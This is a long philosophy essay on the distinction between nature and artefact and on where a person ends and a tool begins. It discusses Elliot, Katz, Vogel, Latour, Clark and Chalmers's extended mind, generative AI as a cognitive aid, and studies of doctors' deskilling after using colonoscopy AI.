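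Morton replaces nature with a picture of living things so closely connected that no one can observe them from outside. If this picture is accurate, humans and their surroundings depend on each other. But this does not yet justify giving up the word "nature", because connected things can still differ. The criticism of nature writing shows even less about the world, since rain and a garden sprinkler can be different kinds of things even if writers describe rain misleadingly.

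### Forgeries and restorations

If a planted tree deserves as much respect as a wild one, a mining company might offer to dig up a forest and plant another. The Australian philosopher Robert Elliot discussed such offers in *Faking Nature* (1982). Suppose a company mines a stretch of sand dunes, then restores them so well that nobody can see a difference. Elliot thinks that something valuable has still been lost. He compares the new dunes to a perfect forgery of a painting, which lacks the part of the original's value that depends on who painted it and when. Likewise, part of the original dunes' value depends on their having formed without human direction. Elliot accepts that the restored dunes are better than a hole in the ground, but he denies that they make up for the loss. He therefore does not think a promise to restore the dunes is a good reason to allow the mine.

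Elliot's comparison between restored landscapes and forged art is a good reply to the claim that only a thing's present qualities can matter. People do care about the history of landscapes, as they do about the history of diamonds. It is less clear why they should prefer a history without human involvement. We admire a Vermeer as the painter's achievement, but the dunes are nobody's achievement. A forger also deceives the buyer, while a restorer can avoid deceiving visitors by putting up a sign. The American philosopher Andrew Light later distinguished restorations that serve as an excuse for new damage from those that repair old damage. Elliot's complaint is persuasive against the mining company, but it has little force against volunteers who replant a quarry that someone else abandoned fifty years ago.

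The philosopher Eric Katz goes further and claims that restored land is not nature at all. *The Call of the Wild* (Katz, 1992) starts from his encounters with the white-tailed deer of Fire Island and argues that nature has value to the extent that it avoids modification by human technology. In *Artefacts and Functions*, Katz (1993) adds that artefacts always result from human intention and design and have functions, while natural things are independent of human purposes and have none. (A heart has a biological function, so he must mean a function that somebody gave it.) People who restore a marsh design it for a purpose, so on this account they have made an artefact.

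Katz also objects to this on moral grounds. According to King, Katz holds that people who impose a design on nature take away its autonomy and so dominate it. The same objection applies to engineering the climate to limit warming, and to moving species to places where they can survive it. Ned Hettinger and Wayne Ouderkirk complained that his argument would rule out every attempt at restoration, and Katz addressed their complaint in *Understanding Moral Limits in the Duality of Artifacts and Nature*. In *Preserving the distinction between nature and artifact*, he is more flexible about policy and says that the usefulness of the concept of nature depends on the facts of each situation.

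### Vogel and the shopping mall

The American philosopher Steven Vogel thinks that Katz and Elliot have misunderstood artefacts. In *The Nature of Artifacts* (2003), he objects that Katz ties an artefact too closely to its maker's intentions, and he develops the point in *Thinking Like a Mall* (2015). Bakers rely on chemical processes inside millions of yeast cells that they cannot fully understand or predict. They can put flour, water and yeast together, but they cannot make the dough rise by deciding that it should. Vogel's argument is roughly this:

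1. Katz and others separate natural things from artefacts by saying that natural things are independent of human intentions.
2. Whoever makes an artefact sets off processes that he or she does not fully understand and cannot fully foresee.
3. So every artefact is to some degree independent of human intentions.
4. Therefore independence of human intentions does not separate natural things from artefacts.

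Vogel applies this to restoration, where people can intend for unintended processes to take over. Someone who blocks the drains in a former marsh and sows some seed then waits for the water, insects and weather to do most of the restoration. Vogel says the wildness is there throughout, and that the restorers use it rather than produce it.

The book's title alludes to "Thinking Like a Mountain", an essay by the conservationist Aldo Leopold. Vogel's equivalent of the mountain is a shopping mall in Columbus, Ohio, which opened in 1989 as an expensive attempt to revive the city centre. Economic changes that its planners had not foreseen caused it to decline, and wreckers pulled it down twenty years after it opened. Vogel sees "a kind of independence from human beings" in the mall's unpredictable history. He suggests that the mall, like an organism, can have a good or purpose of its own.

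The second premise is true, and it usefully corrects the idea that makers understand whatever they make. But Vogel changes the meaning of "independent" before he reaches his conclusion. Katz's natural things are independent because they came into existence without anyone's purpose, whereas the mall is independent because it behaved in ways that nobody wanted or expected. A mountain may be independent in both senses, but the mall exists only because developers planned it.

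The suggestion that a mall has a good of its own needs a separate argument. A deer that starves is itself worse off. When a mall empties, shopkeepers lose their income and owners their investment, but it is hard to say what the mall itself has lost. The mall's unpredictable behaviour is not enough to show that it has a good of its own, since dice are unpredictable too.

Vogel's examples also depend on a distinction between what people contribute and what they find already at work. In baking, a person supplies the recipe but yeast produces the gas. Similarly, if restorers use wildness rather than produce it, then wildness is something they did not make. So the argument supports the claim that artefacts depend on processes nobody made. But it gives no reason to deny that there is a line between the natural and the artificial, and it even helps to draw one within a single artefact, such as a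 loaf of bread.

Vogel also argues from the example of a house. Its timber came from managed forests, which replaced older forests where Native Americans had already logged and set fires. He concludes that the material people work on is always partly the product of earlier human work. Anderson, reviewing the book, quotes him as saying that "nothing in nature is separate from human society". Jepson (2026), in *Is “Nature” Out of the Woods?*, therefore groups him with McKibben as a "postnaturalist". But McKibben mourns a nature that people destroyed within living memory, while Vogel thinks people should never have defined nature as what human practices leave unaffected.

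The word "partly" matters in this argument because fires changed which trees grew, but no human practice created photosynthesis, and trees existed before people did. *Environmentalism Without Nature?* traces Vogel's view to the work of the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács, where Vogel found the idea that human labour mediates everything in material reality. Perhaps people do come to know and reach things only through some kind of work, but the things themselves can exist without it. A distant star, for example, doesn't depend on the telescopes and salaries that astronomers need to study it.

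Vogel's purpose is partly political. Following Marx, he calls people alienated when they fail to recognise something as their own product and it confronts them as a foreign power. He thinks environmentalists who look for a nature apart from humanity are alienated in this way, because they overlook the world people have built together. His remedy is a democracy in which citizens discuss and decide together what kind of environment to live in. As far as anyone knows, only human beings can take part in that discussion. So although Vogel wants to do without the concept of nature, he still gives human beings a position that mountains and malls do not have.

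### Latour and the ozone hole

In *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991), Bruno Latour argues that modern people have always insisted on the line between nature and society while ignoring it in their work. They insist on it through what he calls "purification", sorting the world into nature, which scientists discover, and society, which people make and govern. Their work involves "translation", linking natural and social things into new combinations, which he calls hybrids.

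Latour begins with a newspaper article about the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The article moves from the chemistry of the upper atmosphere to the production lines of chemical companies, then to refrigerators, heads of state and the rights of future generations. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators were doing the work of translation, because they unknowingly connected kitchens with the stratosphere. Purification starts when a university gives the molecules to its chemists, the companies to its economists and the treaty to its lawyers. Each department then studies something that looks purely natural or purely social, and nobody studies the ozone hole as a whole.

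Latour's argument goes like this:

1. Modern people think they differ from all others because they keep nature and society apart.
2. In practice, they mix nature and society on a larger scale than anyone before them.
3. They can mix so freely because their official picture has no place for mixtures, so nobody has to answer for them.
4. Therefore they have never been modern in their own sense of the word, and they should bring hybrids openly into politics.

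The first two premises are plausible as broad history. The third is a conjecture about causes that is hard to test. Latour argues that the peoples he calls premodern think carefully about every hybrid and therefore produce few of them. But industrial societies also have coal, cheap transport and large laboratories, which might explain why they produce so many hybrids even if their theory of nature played no part.

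Latour thinks the whole network around the ozone hole comes first, and people arrive at "nature" and "society" only by sorting it afterwards. In his view the ozone hole is not a mixture of a natural part and a social part, because there is no line between the two until somebody draws one. The newspaper article supports only the weaker claim that chemistry and politics affect each other. To reach the stronger claim, Latour also needs his theory that the sorting produces the two categories instead of discovering them.

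The Swedish writer Andreas Malm attacks this theory in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), pointing out that two things can combine and still be distinct. Following the British philosopher Kate Soper, he defines nature as the structures and processes that people did not create and that everything they do depends on. Nature in this sense does not have to be untouched, so McKibben's argument fails at its first premise. Gravity and photosynthesis still operate on a warmer planet. Malm thinks society consists of the same matter as everything else but has properties, such as ownership and planning, that the carbon cycle lacks.

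Malm's case for keeping the distinction is practical. To stop a harm, people have to find causes they can change. Global warming results from decisions and institutions, together with physical regularities that no decision can alter. Anyone who refuses to separate the two will not know where to intervene, so people need the distinction more as nature and society mix more thoroughly. Schiemann makes a similar point about climate models, but Malm also wants to know which companies and governments to hold responsible.

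Latour gives the example of ozone depletion. Ultraviolet light breaks up chlorofluorocarbons and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Laws cannot change that reaction, but companies can stop making the chemicals, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production.

A follower of Latour could answer that nobody needed the categories of nature and society to do this. Researchers traced particular molecules to particular factories. They had to distinguish refrigerators from volcanoes, which is much easier than distinguishing society from nature. This reply is good but incomplete, because refrigerators and volcanoes go on different lists for the reason that people make refrigerators and could make them differently, which is the distinction Malm wants.

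Malm's argument still conflates what people have caused with what they can change. People made nuclear waste but cannot speed up its decay, and they can drain a malarial swamp that nobody made. Assigning blame requires knowing what people caused, while preventing further harm requires knowing what they can change. Drawing a single line between nature and society does not fully settle either question, but it does help to identify what people caused, and Latour gives no good reason to stop asking about that.

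### Blok's return to the Earth

In his chapter of de Boer and Zwier's collection, the Dutch philosopher Vincent Blok takes a phenomenological approach to the subject. He criticises the German phenomenologist Martin Heidegger for neglecting particular devices in his search for the general understanding of the world that lies behind them. He also criticises postphenomenologists, who study the devices but tend to neglect that understanding. Blok thinks that the devices and the understanding affect each other, and gives the mechanical clock as an example.

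Someone who looks at a station clock and says that his train left early takes for granted that time is a line of equal intervals, on which trains can be early or late. Blok argues that inventors needed this understanding of time to build a clock that counts intervals. But the spread of mechanical clocks also established this understanding, and displaced an older one that followed the cycles of the sun and the growth of plants. If so, a device can change how the world in general appears to people, which Heidegger denied.

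This historical claim is open to question. Water clocks and candle clocks measured stretches of time long before mechanical clocks did, and the hands of a mechanical clock move in a circle. Blok says the change came with the spread of the clock, not its invention, which makes the claim more plausible but harder to check, because railways, factory hours and wages spread in many of the same places.

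Blok's argument about the Earth does not depend on this history. A clock is made in a factory from mined materials, and the waste has to go somewhere. Quartz clocks depend on crystals and cheap electronic parts. Water, wind and fire wear devices out, and materials limit which designs are possible. Blok finds that these limits also apply to devices that run on AI, once somebody examines their inner workings.

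These facts matter for phenomenology because its founder, Edmund Husserl, asked philosophers to set aside whether things exist outside experience so that they could study how things appear. Blok thinks global warming has made this method a mistake. The Earth's materials and processes limit every technology, whether or not anyone experiences them, so a description of how a clock appears to its owner leaves out much of what makes the clock possible. He calls his alternative "ecological hermeneutic phenomenology". "Hermeneutic" means concerned with interpretation, and "ecological" means that it includes the conditions on Earth that a technology depends on.

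A follower of Husserl could reply that we can set a question aside for one purpose without denying that it matters. A musicologist can study how a violin sounds without asking which forest the wood came from. Blok would have to show that we cannot understand even how a clock appears without considering its materials. His examples do not quite show this, though they do show that understanding technology as a whole requires more than a description of experience.

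Blok's argument supports the claim that technology depends on nature, but not the reverse. Every clock depends on the Earth, which existed for more than four billion years without clocks. Blok also insists that the Earth is more than what humans experience or make, which gives him a reason to keep the distinction between what humans make and what they make it from.

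## Where a person ends and a tool begins

Several philosophers think that skilled use can make a tool part of a person, or at least part of how the person perceives or thinks. Most people would say that a carpenter's hammer is not part of him, though he depends on it, just as Blok's clock depends on the Earth without being the same thing. Some of the philosophers start from what it is like to use a tool, and others from the role that an object such as a notebook plays in remembering.

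### The hammer and the cane

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger observed that a carpenter who is hammering well hardly notices the hammer and attends instead to what he is building. Heidegger called things encountered in this way "ready-to-hand". If the hammer proves too heavy or its head works loose, the carpenter notices it as a tool that is failing, and it becomes "unready-to-hand". If he stops work and considers its shape and weight as he might those of any other object, it is "present-at-hand".

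Heidegger argued that people use things before they perceive them as bare objects with properties, and he thought many philosophers had this order backwards. His reason was that people spend most of their lives absorbed in using things and have to interrupt that use to see a hammer as a mere object. Romele (2024), in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, treats the broken hammer as an invitation to reflect. When it breaks, the carpenter can realise he had been treating it all along as something useful and meaningful.

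Heidegger's carpenter doesn't notice his hammer while he is using it, but this doesn't make the hammer part of him. He doesn't notice the floor either, and nobody thinks the floor is part of him. Heidegger was describing how things appear to people who use them. His later account of modern technology as "enframing", a way of understanding everything as a resource, is about a different subject.

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty argued that a blind person who is practised with a cane no longer perceives it as an object. A beginner feels the handle pressing on his palm and has to work out what the cane has hit, whereas a practised user feels the kerb itself, at the tip. Merleau-Ponty compared this with a woman who keeps the feather in her hat clear of a doorway without measuring, and with a driver who can see whether his car will fit through a gap. Ihde later called this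 kind of connection with a tool an embodiment relation.

A blind man perceives *through* his cane, but not through the floor. A walker also perceives through her shoes, because she feels gravel through the soles. Anyone who counts the cane as part of the person for that reason should probably count the shoes too, and accept that people have parts they can take off. People already lose parts such as hair and milk teeth, so this isn't absurd, though it sounds odd. Still, the blind man's experience would be the same whether or not perceiving through a thing is enough to make it part of him.

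### A faulty computer mouse

Heidegger's account relied on readers recognising their own experience in it. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, tried to test part of it in a laboratory. They asked students to play a simple computer game while counting backwards aloud in threes. A dot on the screen moved away from the pointer, and the students had to use the mouse to keep the dot near the centre. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer began to jump around its proper position, which made the mouse hard to control but not useless. After a few seconds, the mouse worked normally again.

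In the first experiment, six students played six trials each with an infrared marker strapped to the ring finger. Dotov and colleagues studied the small fluctuations in how the hand sped up and slowed down. Fluctuations that are unrelated to earlier ones are called white noise, while fluctuations that are related over long stretches of time are closer to pink noise. The researchers measured the pattern on a scale where white noise is 0.5 and ideal pink noise is 1. Some scientists take pink noise as a sign that the parts of a system keep altering one another's behaviour instead of each doing a fixed job.

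Dotov and colleagues predicted that the pattern would be closer to pink noise when the mouse worked and would lose that structure when it malfunctioned. The number fell during the fault, though it stayed just above the level of white noise, and recovered afterwards. They had hoped for a clean switch from one pattern to the other, but they point out that Heidegger also treated a faulty tool as an intermediate case, since the person is still using it.

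The second experiment tested attention. Thirteen people played one trial each, with a fault that lasted six seconds. The researchers left out two who let the dot escape and two who stopped counting when the fault began and never resumed. The other nine counted more slowly during the fault and then returned to their earlier speed, as we would expect if the mouse had begun to require attention.

Dotov and colleagues conclude that hand and mouse form a single system during smooth use, and that a fault in the mouse disrupts it. The counting result is weak evidence for this, because an unrelated distraction would probably have slowed the counting too. The noise result is more interesting, but the noise was measured at the finger, and someone making hasty corrections will move her hand differently whether or not the mouse was ever part of her. Pink noise also occurs in heartbeats and walking, so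 finding it at the hand does not show where the system ends.

The researchers also left the mouse itself intact and changed only the link between its movements and the pointer's. If that was enough to remove the mouse from the system, then the mouse had been a part because it worked properly, and it could be a part one second and not the next. *The Over-Extended Mind?*, which discusses the experiment, sums up the idea that people see through familiar tools as "The tools are us." An experiment in which six students used a mouse with a jumping pointer cannot establish that much, but it does support Heidegger's description of how people notice a tool when it fails.

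### Rakes and rods

Other researchers have looked for the effects of tools in the brain. In 1996, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from brain cells that respond both when something touches the hand and when the animal sees something near the hand. According to the review *Tool-use*, after the monkeys had used the rake for a few minutes to get food that was otherwise out of reach, the region in which a visible object would activate these cells had grown along the rake.

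Iriki and colleagues thought that the monkeys' body schema had changed to include the rake. *Tool-use* offers another reading, in which the cells had come to cover the space that the monkey could now reach. On that reading, the rake need not have become part of the monkey's body. Someone who is given a ladder may well revise her sense of which apples she can pick without the ladder becoming part of her body.

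Experiments on people have mostly concerned "peripersonal space", the region close to the body in which the brain combines sight and touch. Nicholas Holmes and colleagues gave people a long tool to hold in each hand. Participants felt a vibration at the thumb or forefinger and used foot pedals to report where they had felt it, while ignoring a light near the handle, halfway along the tool or at its tip. A light in a misleading position interferes with the answer, normally more when it is near the hand.

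After people had done a task with the tips or shafts of the tools, lights at the tips interfered more than lights halfway along. The opposite should have happened if tools simply stretched the space around the hand. After people had used only the handles, the lights nearest their hands interfered most.

Holmes distinguished three ways that using a tool might change the space around the hand. That space might stretch along the whole tool, a separate region might be added at the tool's working end, or the region might move from the hand to the working end. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip*, a 2023 study, sets out these possibilities, and its title matches the third. In 2012, Holmes re-analysed seven tool-use experiments, one of them unpublished. He found that tools did not literally extend the space near the body, and the effects were small.

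*Tool-use reshapes the boundaries of body and peripersonal space representations* (Canzoneri, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence on the other side. After people used a metre-long tool to reach for distant objects, their peripersonal space extended along the tool, and they perceived their forearms as longer and narrower. According to the review *The Embodiment of Objects*, such effects require using a tool actively and for a purpose, not merely holding it.

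Researchers disagree about what changes, but they largely agree that using a tool matters more than mere contact with it. This fits Merleau-Ponty's view that a cane becomes part of the body schema through practice. However, all these experiments measure how the brain represents the body and its surroundings. An arm can feel longer after someone uses a grabber, but its length hasn't changed. Likewise, the brain's representation of a rake as part of the hand may be useful but false.

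In 2018, Luke Miller and colleagues found that people holding a wooden rod, similar to a cane, could tell quite accurately where along its length an object had struck it. The rod vibrates differently depending on where it is hit, and a computer model of the nerve endings in the hand suggested that they could pick up this pattern very quickly. Part of the sensing therefore happens in the rod, before any nerve responds. Miller and colleagues concluded that the nervous system treats such a tool as a sensory extension of the body.

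This is the best experimental support for Merleau-Ponty's description, because it explains how someone could feel a kerb at the end of a stick. A sceptic could still say that the rod carries information *to* the person's sense of touch, as the string of a tin-can telephone carries a voice to someone's ear. The listener needs the string's vibrations to hear the voice, but we do not usually count the string as part of her ear. More accurate measurements of the rod would not settle this disagreement.

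### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a way to decide where a person's thinking ends and a tool begins in *The Extended Mind* (1998). One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players do turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers think that if a chip in the player's head turned the shapes instead, we would call it part of her thinking.

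Clark and Chalmers's general rule, known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world belongs to a person's cognitive process if it does a job we would readily count as cognitive were it done inside the head. The test is what the thing does, regardless of where it is or whether it looks like a brain.

The most famous example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. The argument is roughly as follows:

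1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was stored in her memory and ready to guide what she did.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same job for him.
3. What makes something a belief is the job it does, not whether it lies inside the skin.
4. Therefore Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and his mind includes the notebook.

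Clark and Chalmers reject the obvious objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe the museum was on 53rd Street when he read it. They think this explanation adds a needless step, since nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. They say using the notebook is as ordinary for Otto as using memory is for Inga.

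Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting an object as part of a person's mind, since otherwise their argument would include every book he owns. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can easily get information from it, and automatically trusts what he finds. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it earlier, but Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

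These conditions are vague about how often Otto must consult the notebook and how quickly he must find the page. But they exclude an encyclopaedia that he opens once a year and a notebook that belongs to someone else. Clark and Chalmers therefore move the line between a person and the rest of the world beyond the skin without removing it, and someone who wanted to show that there is no such line would need a different argument.

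### A ship's navigators

The American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied thinking that is harder to attribute to any one mind. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how a navigation team on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through an instrument and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew a line on the chart for each one. Three lines usually made a small triangle, which showed roughly where the ship was.

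Hutchins concluded from a ship's navigation team that a group with its instruments can have cognitive properties that no member has. The sailors taking bearings on landmarks did not know the ship's position, and the plotter could work it out without seeing the landmarks. The chart made this easier by turning a problem in trigonometry into one of drawing straight lines. Once, the ship lost power while entering harbour and its gyrocompass failed, so the team had to correct the bearings by arithmetic. After some confusion, they settled into an efficient division of the sums that none of them had planned.

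*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes Hutchins's approach from Clark and Chalmers's. Clark and Chalmers ask when an outside resource belongs to one individual's cognitive system. Hutchins studies how people, instruments and established practices work together, so he does not have to decide where any one sailor ends and the instruments begin.

His claim has familiar parallels, such as a choir singing a chord that no singer in it can sing alone. It is easy to agree that the team *computed* the ship's position. It is much less clear that the team also thought or believed something that its members did not, and the example doesn't show that it did. The sailors also remain distinct from their instruments, because Hutchins can explain the team's success only by saying which parts of the job people did and which parts the chart did.

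### Coupling and parts

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008) and earlier papers that much of this literature rests on one mistake, which is to infer that something is *part* of a cognitive process from the fact that it is *coupled* to that process. A thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip and the air in the room affect each other all day, because the strip controls the heating, but the bending takes place only in the strip. In the same way, Otto's thinking could depend on the notebook at every step and still take place in his head.

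Adams and Aizawa need some account of what makes a process cognitive in order to say where thinking takes place, and they offer two considerations. First, thoughts do not get their meaning from convention, as the words written in the notebook do. Second, people who learn a list tend to remember the beginning and the end better than the middle, and the entries in a notebook show no such pattern. A science that studied human memory and notebooks together would find little in common between them.

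Clark replied that he and Chalmers had never argued from coupling alone. On their account, Otto's reliable connection with his notebook makes the information available, but the entry counts as a belief because of its function. Adams and Aizawa also joked about a pencil that could think because a mathematician was using it. Clark answered that a single brain cell cannot think either, yet it is part of a system that can. That answers the joke, but we still need the parity principle to show that the pencil is like the brain cell.

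The replies on meaning and memory are about equally strong. People can do a sum in their heads by imagining written numerals, and that is surely thinking, even though numerals have their meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa can answer that other mental states, with meaning of their own, must also be involved. If a woman recovered from a brain injury and then remembered the middle of every list as well as the ends, we would not say that she had stopped remembering. But that does not make every store of information a memory. Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory at a coarse level of description but not at a fine one, and neither side has shown which level is right.

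The British philosopher Richard Menary objects that Adams and Aizawa picture a mind that is already complete before it is connected to a pencil. He thinks some kinds of thinking consist in handling symbols on a page, as when someone does a long multiplication that she could not do without the page. This describes long multiplication well, but Robert Rupert, another critic of the extended mind, can accept it and still say that she uses the page without it becoming part of her mind.

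In *Extending the Predictive Mind*, Clark (2022) argues that brain, body and world come to work as a single system because the brain predicts the results of different actions and chooses among them accordingly. If so, it may choose to open a notebook as readily as it chooses to search its own memory. A critic could object that only the brain does the choosing. That asymmetry is real, but some parts of the brain also direct others, and we do not conclude that only the directing parts think.

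Adams and Aizawa are right that depending on a tool, however heavily, does not make it part of the mind. The extended mind thesis survives their objection only if playing the right role in a person's thinking and behavior is enough to make something a belief. Many philosophers accept this and many do not, for reasons unrelated to the notebook example.

### Generative AI as a notebook

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological resources. He sees today's worries as a new version of the complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken people's memories. Among his more encouraging examples is the board game Go, where professional players began to make more original moves after computer programs surpassed them. He also thinks people will have to become better at judging when to trust what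 an AI system tells them.

A chatbot meets some of Otto's conditions better than others. Anyone with a phone can easily consult one at almost any moment. But the company that runs it can withdraw it or replace the model overnight, while Otto's notebook keeps what he wrote in it. A chatbot does worst on the condition that the user has already accepted the information, since people usually ask it for things they do not know. A system that searches only the user's own notes would be much closer to Otto's case.

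Trust is the most difficult condition. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, which is reasonable because he wrote it. A chatbot can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, so a careful user checks its answers, and the more she checks, the less it resembles the notebook. A user who believes whatever it tells her meets the condition perfectly, but it would be strange if gullibility made the chatbot part of her mind. A defender of Clark can reply that people don't trust their own memories without limit either, and sometimes go back to see whether they locked the door. Selective trust may then be enough, but in that case the original condition was too simple.

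Two trials described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, suggest that access to a capable system does not by itself make a doctor and the system perform well together. In the first, which was randomised, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so doctors may fail to benefit from good advice. In the other trial, a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI. Neither result refutes Clark, since these doctors had not lived with the system for years as Otto had with his notebook. But if a tool has to be integrated into a person's thinking before it extends their mind, access to it is not enough.

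A chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook in that it supplies new material, while the notebook returns only what he put into it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, introduce the term "midtended" for such cases, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend outside the body. For example, a woman writing an email may accept a suggested ending that had not occurred to her, choosing words she had not intended beforehand.

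But her husband might have suggested the same ending, and he would still be a separate person. So something can shape a person's thought while she is thinking it without being part of her. Clark, who has worked on these questions for more than thirty years, told an interviewer for Dropbox's company blog that the principles that determine whether a technology enhances the mind are "remarkably elusive".

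### Doctors without their AI

Clark and Chalmers noted that removing the external part of an extended system makes the person perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. So switching off an AI system might seem to be a way to find out whether it has become part of someone's thinking.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published something like this test in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not others. According to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than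 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres had the AI and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards.

The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference was not statistically significant. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That was a smaller share than before they had the AI, which is surprising if the AI had extended their abilities and suggests that something else had also changed.

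Several other things might explain the fall. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so it could only compare their performance before and after they were exposed to it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with more than 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

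The patients differed too, but some of the differences would not explain the fall in the detection rate. The later group had more men (45% against 38%), and men were more likely to have an adenoma, which should have raised the rate. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for differences they had measured.

Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, it barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group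 did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss might be temporary. But Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at a single Japanese centre, counts against this explanation. Half of the examination rooms there had AI, and detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. Doctors tend to improve over that time, though, which could have hidden a small loss. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems about right.

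Even if better studies confirmed that the doctors had lost skill, this would not show that the AI had become part of their thinking. People lose skills they do not practise, whether or not the thing that replaced the practice was part of them. Someone whose wife always does the driving may become a worse driver. Similarly, a man whose leg has been in plaster for six weeks walks less well because his muscles have wasted, although the plaster he relied on was never part of his leg.

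A defender of the extended mind might answer that the doctors' brains had reorganised around the AI, so removing it left only half of a system. A little evidence for this comes from an experiment, cited by both Zhou and Pedersen et al., in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when an AI was marking growths, as if they had left some of the searching to it. But we would expect the same of a person who had learned to rely on a good assistant. Both explanations predict that performance will drop when the AI is switched off, so we can't use the drop to decide between them.

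Evidence for extension would have to come from how the doctors work while the AI is on. Otto does not weigh each entry in his notebook, and the skilled user of a cane does not attend to the cane. But when the colonoscopy system draws a box on the screen, the doctor has to decide whether there is a growth inside it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the accompanying sound disturbing and the false alarms tiring. In Heidegger's terms, a tool that its user has to keep attending to is closer to the hammer with the loose head than to the one the carpenter has forgotten he is holding. Doctors could certainly come to depend on such a tool, and the Polish study gives some reason to worry that they do, but it is not evidence of extension.

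## How technologies shape perception and action

The box on the colonoscopy screen affects where the doctor looks and what she does next, whether or not it is part of her thinking. Postphenomenologists call this technological mediation, meaning that the technologies people use shape what they perceive and do. A thermal camera shows a warm animal in a dark wood but not the colour of its fur, so a ranger who uses one will find the animal more easily but may not recognise the species. This is true whether or not we count the camera as part of the ranger.

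In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde distinguished four relations people can have with a technology. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek presents them as formulas in *Cyborg intentionality* (2008). In these formulas, an arrow stands for a person's intentionality, and brackets either join things the person experiences together or enclose things the person is not attending to.

| Relation | Formula | Example |
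|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | A woman looks at the street through her glasses without noticing them |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | She reads a thermometer and learns that it is cold outside |
| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | She answers a cash machine's questions to get money |
| Background | human (– technology – world) | Her refrigerator switches itself on while she reads in the next room |

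The blind man's cane belongs in the first row with the glasses. The thermometer differs from both because its user looks *at* it and must know how to read it. "Alterity" means otherness. Ihde calls a technology in this relation a quasi-other because people deal with a cash machine, for example, somewhat as they would with a bank clerk.

The relations describe how a device is used at a given moment, so one device can appear in every row. A man may talk to his sister through his phone, read a map on it and argue with an automated menu while the phone downloads an update he doesn't know about.

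Ihde also held that a technology can have several stable uses, which he called multistability. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (Rosenberger, 2024) gives the example of a pen, which people make and buy for writing but can also use as a weapon. Its shape and material still rule out other uses, such as sheltering from the rain. Users can therefore give a technology a purpose its designer did not intend, but only within these physical limits.

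Rosenberger calls a technology's most common use its dominant stability, and studies how people defend it. People can use a bench as a seat or a bed, for example. When a city adds armrests in the middle, people can still sit there, but a homeless person can no longer lie down.

### Implants, recorders and telescopes

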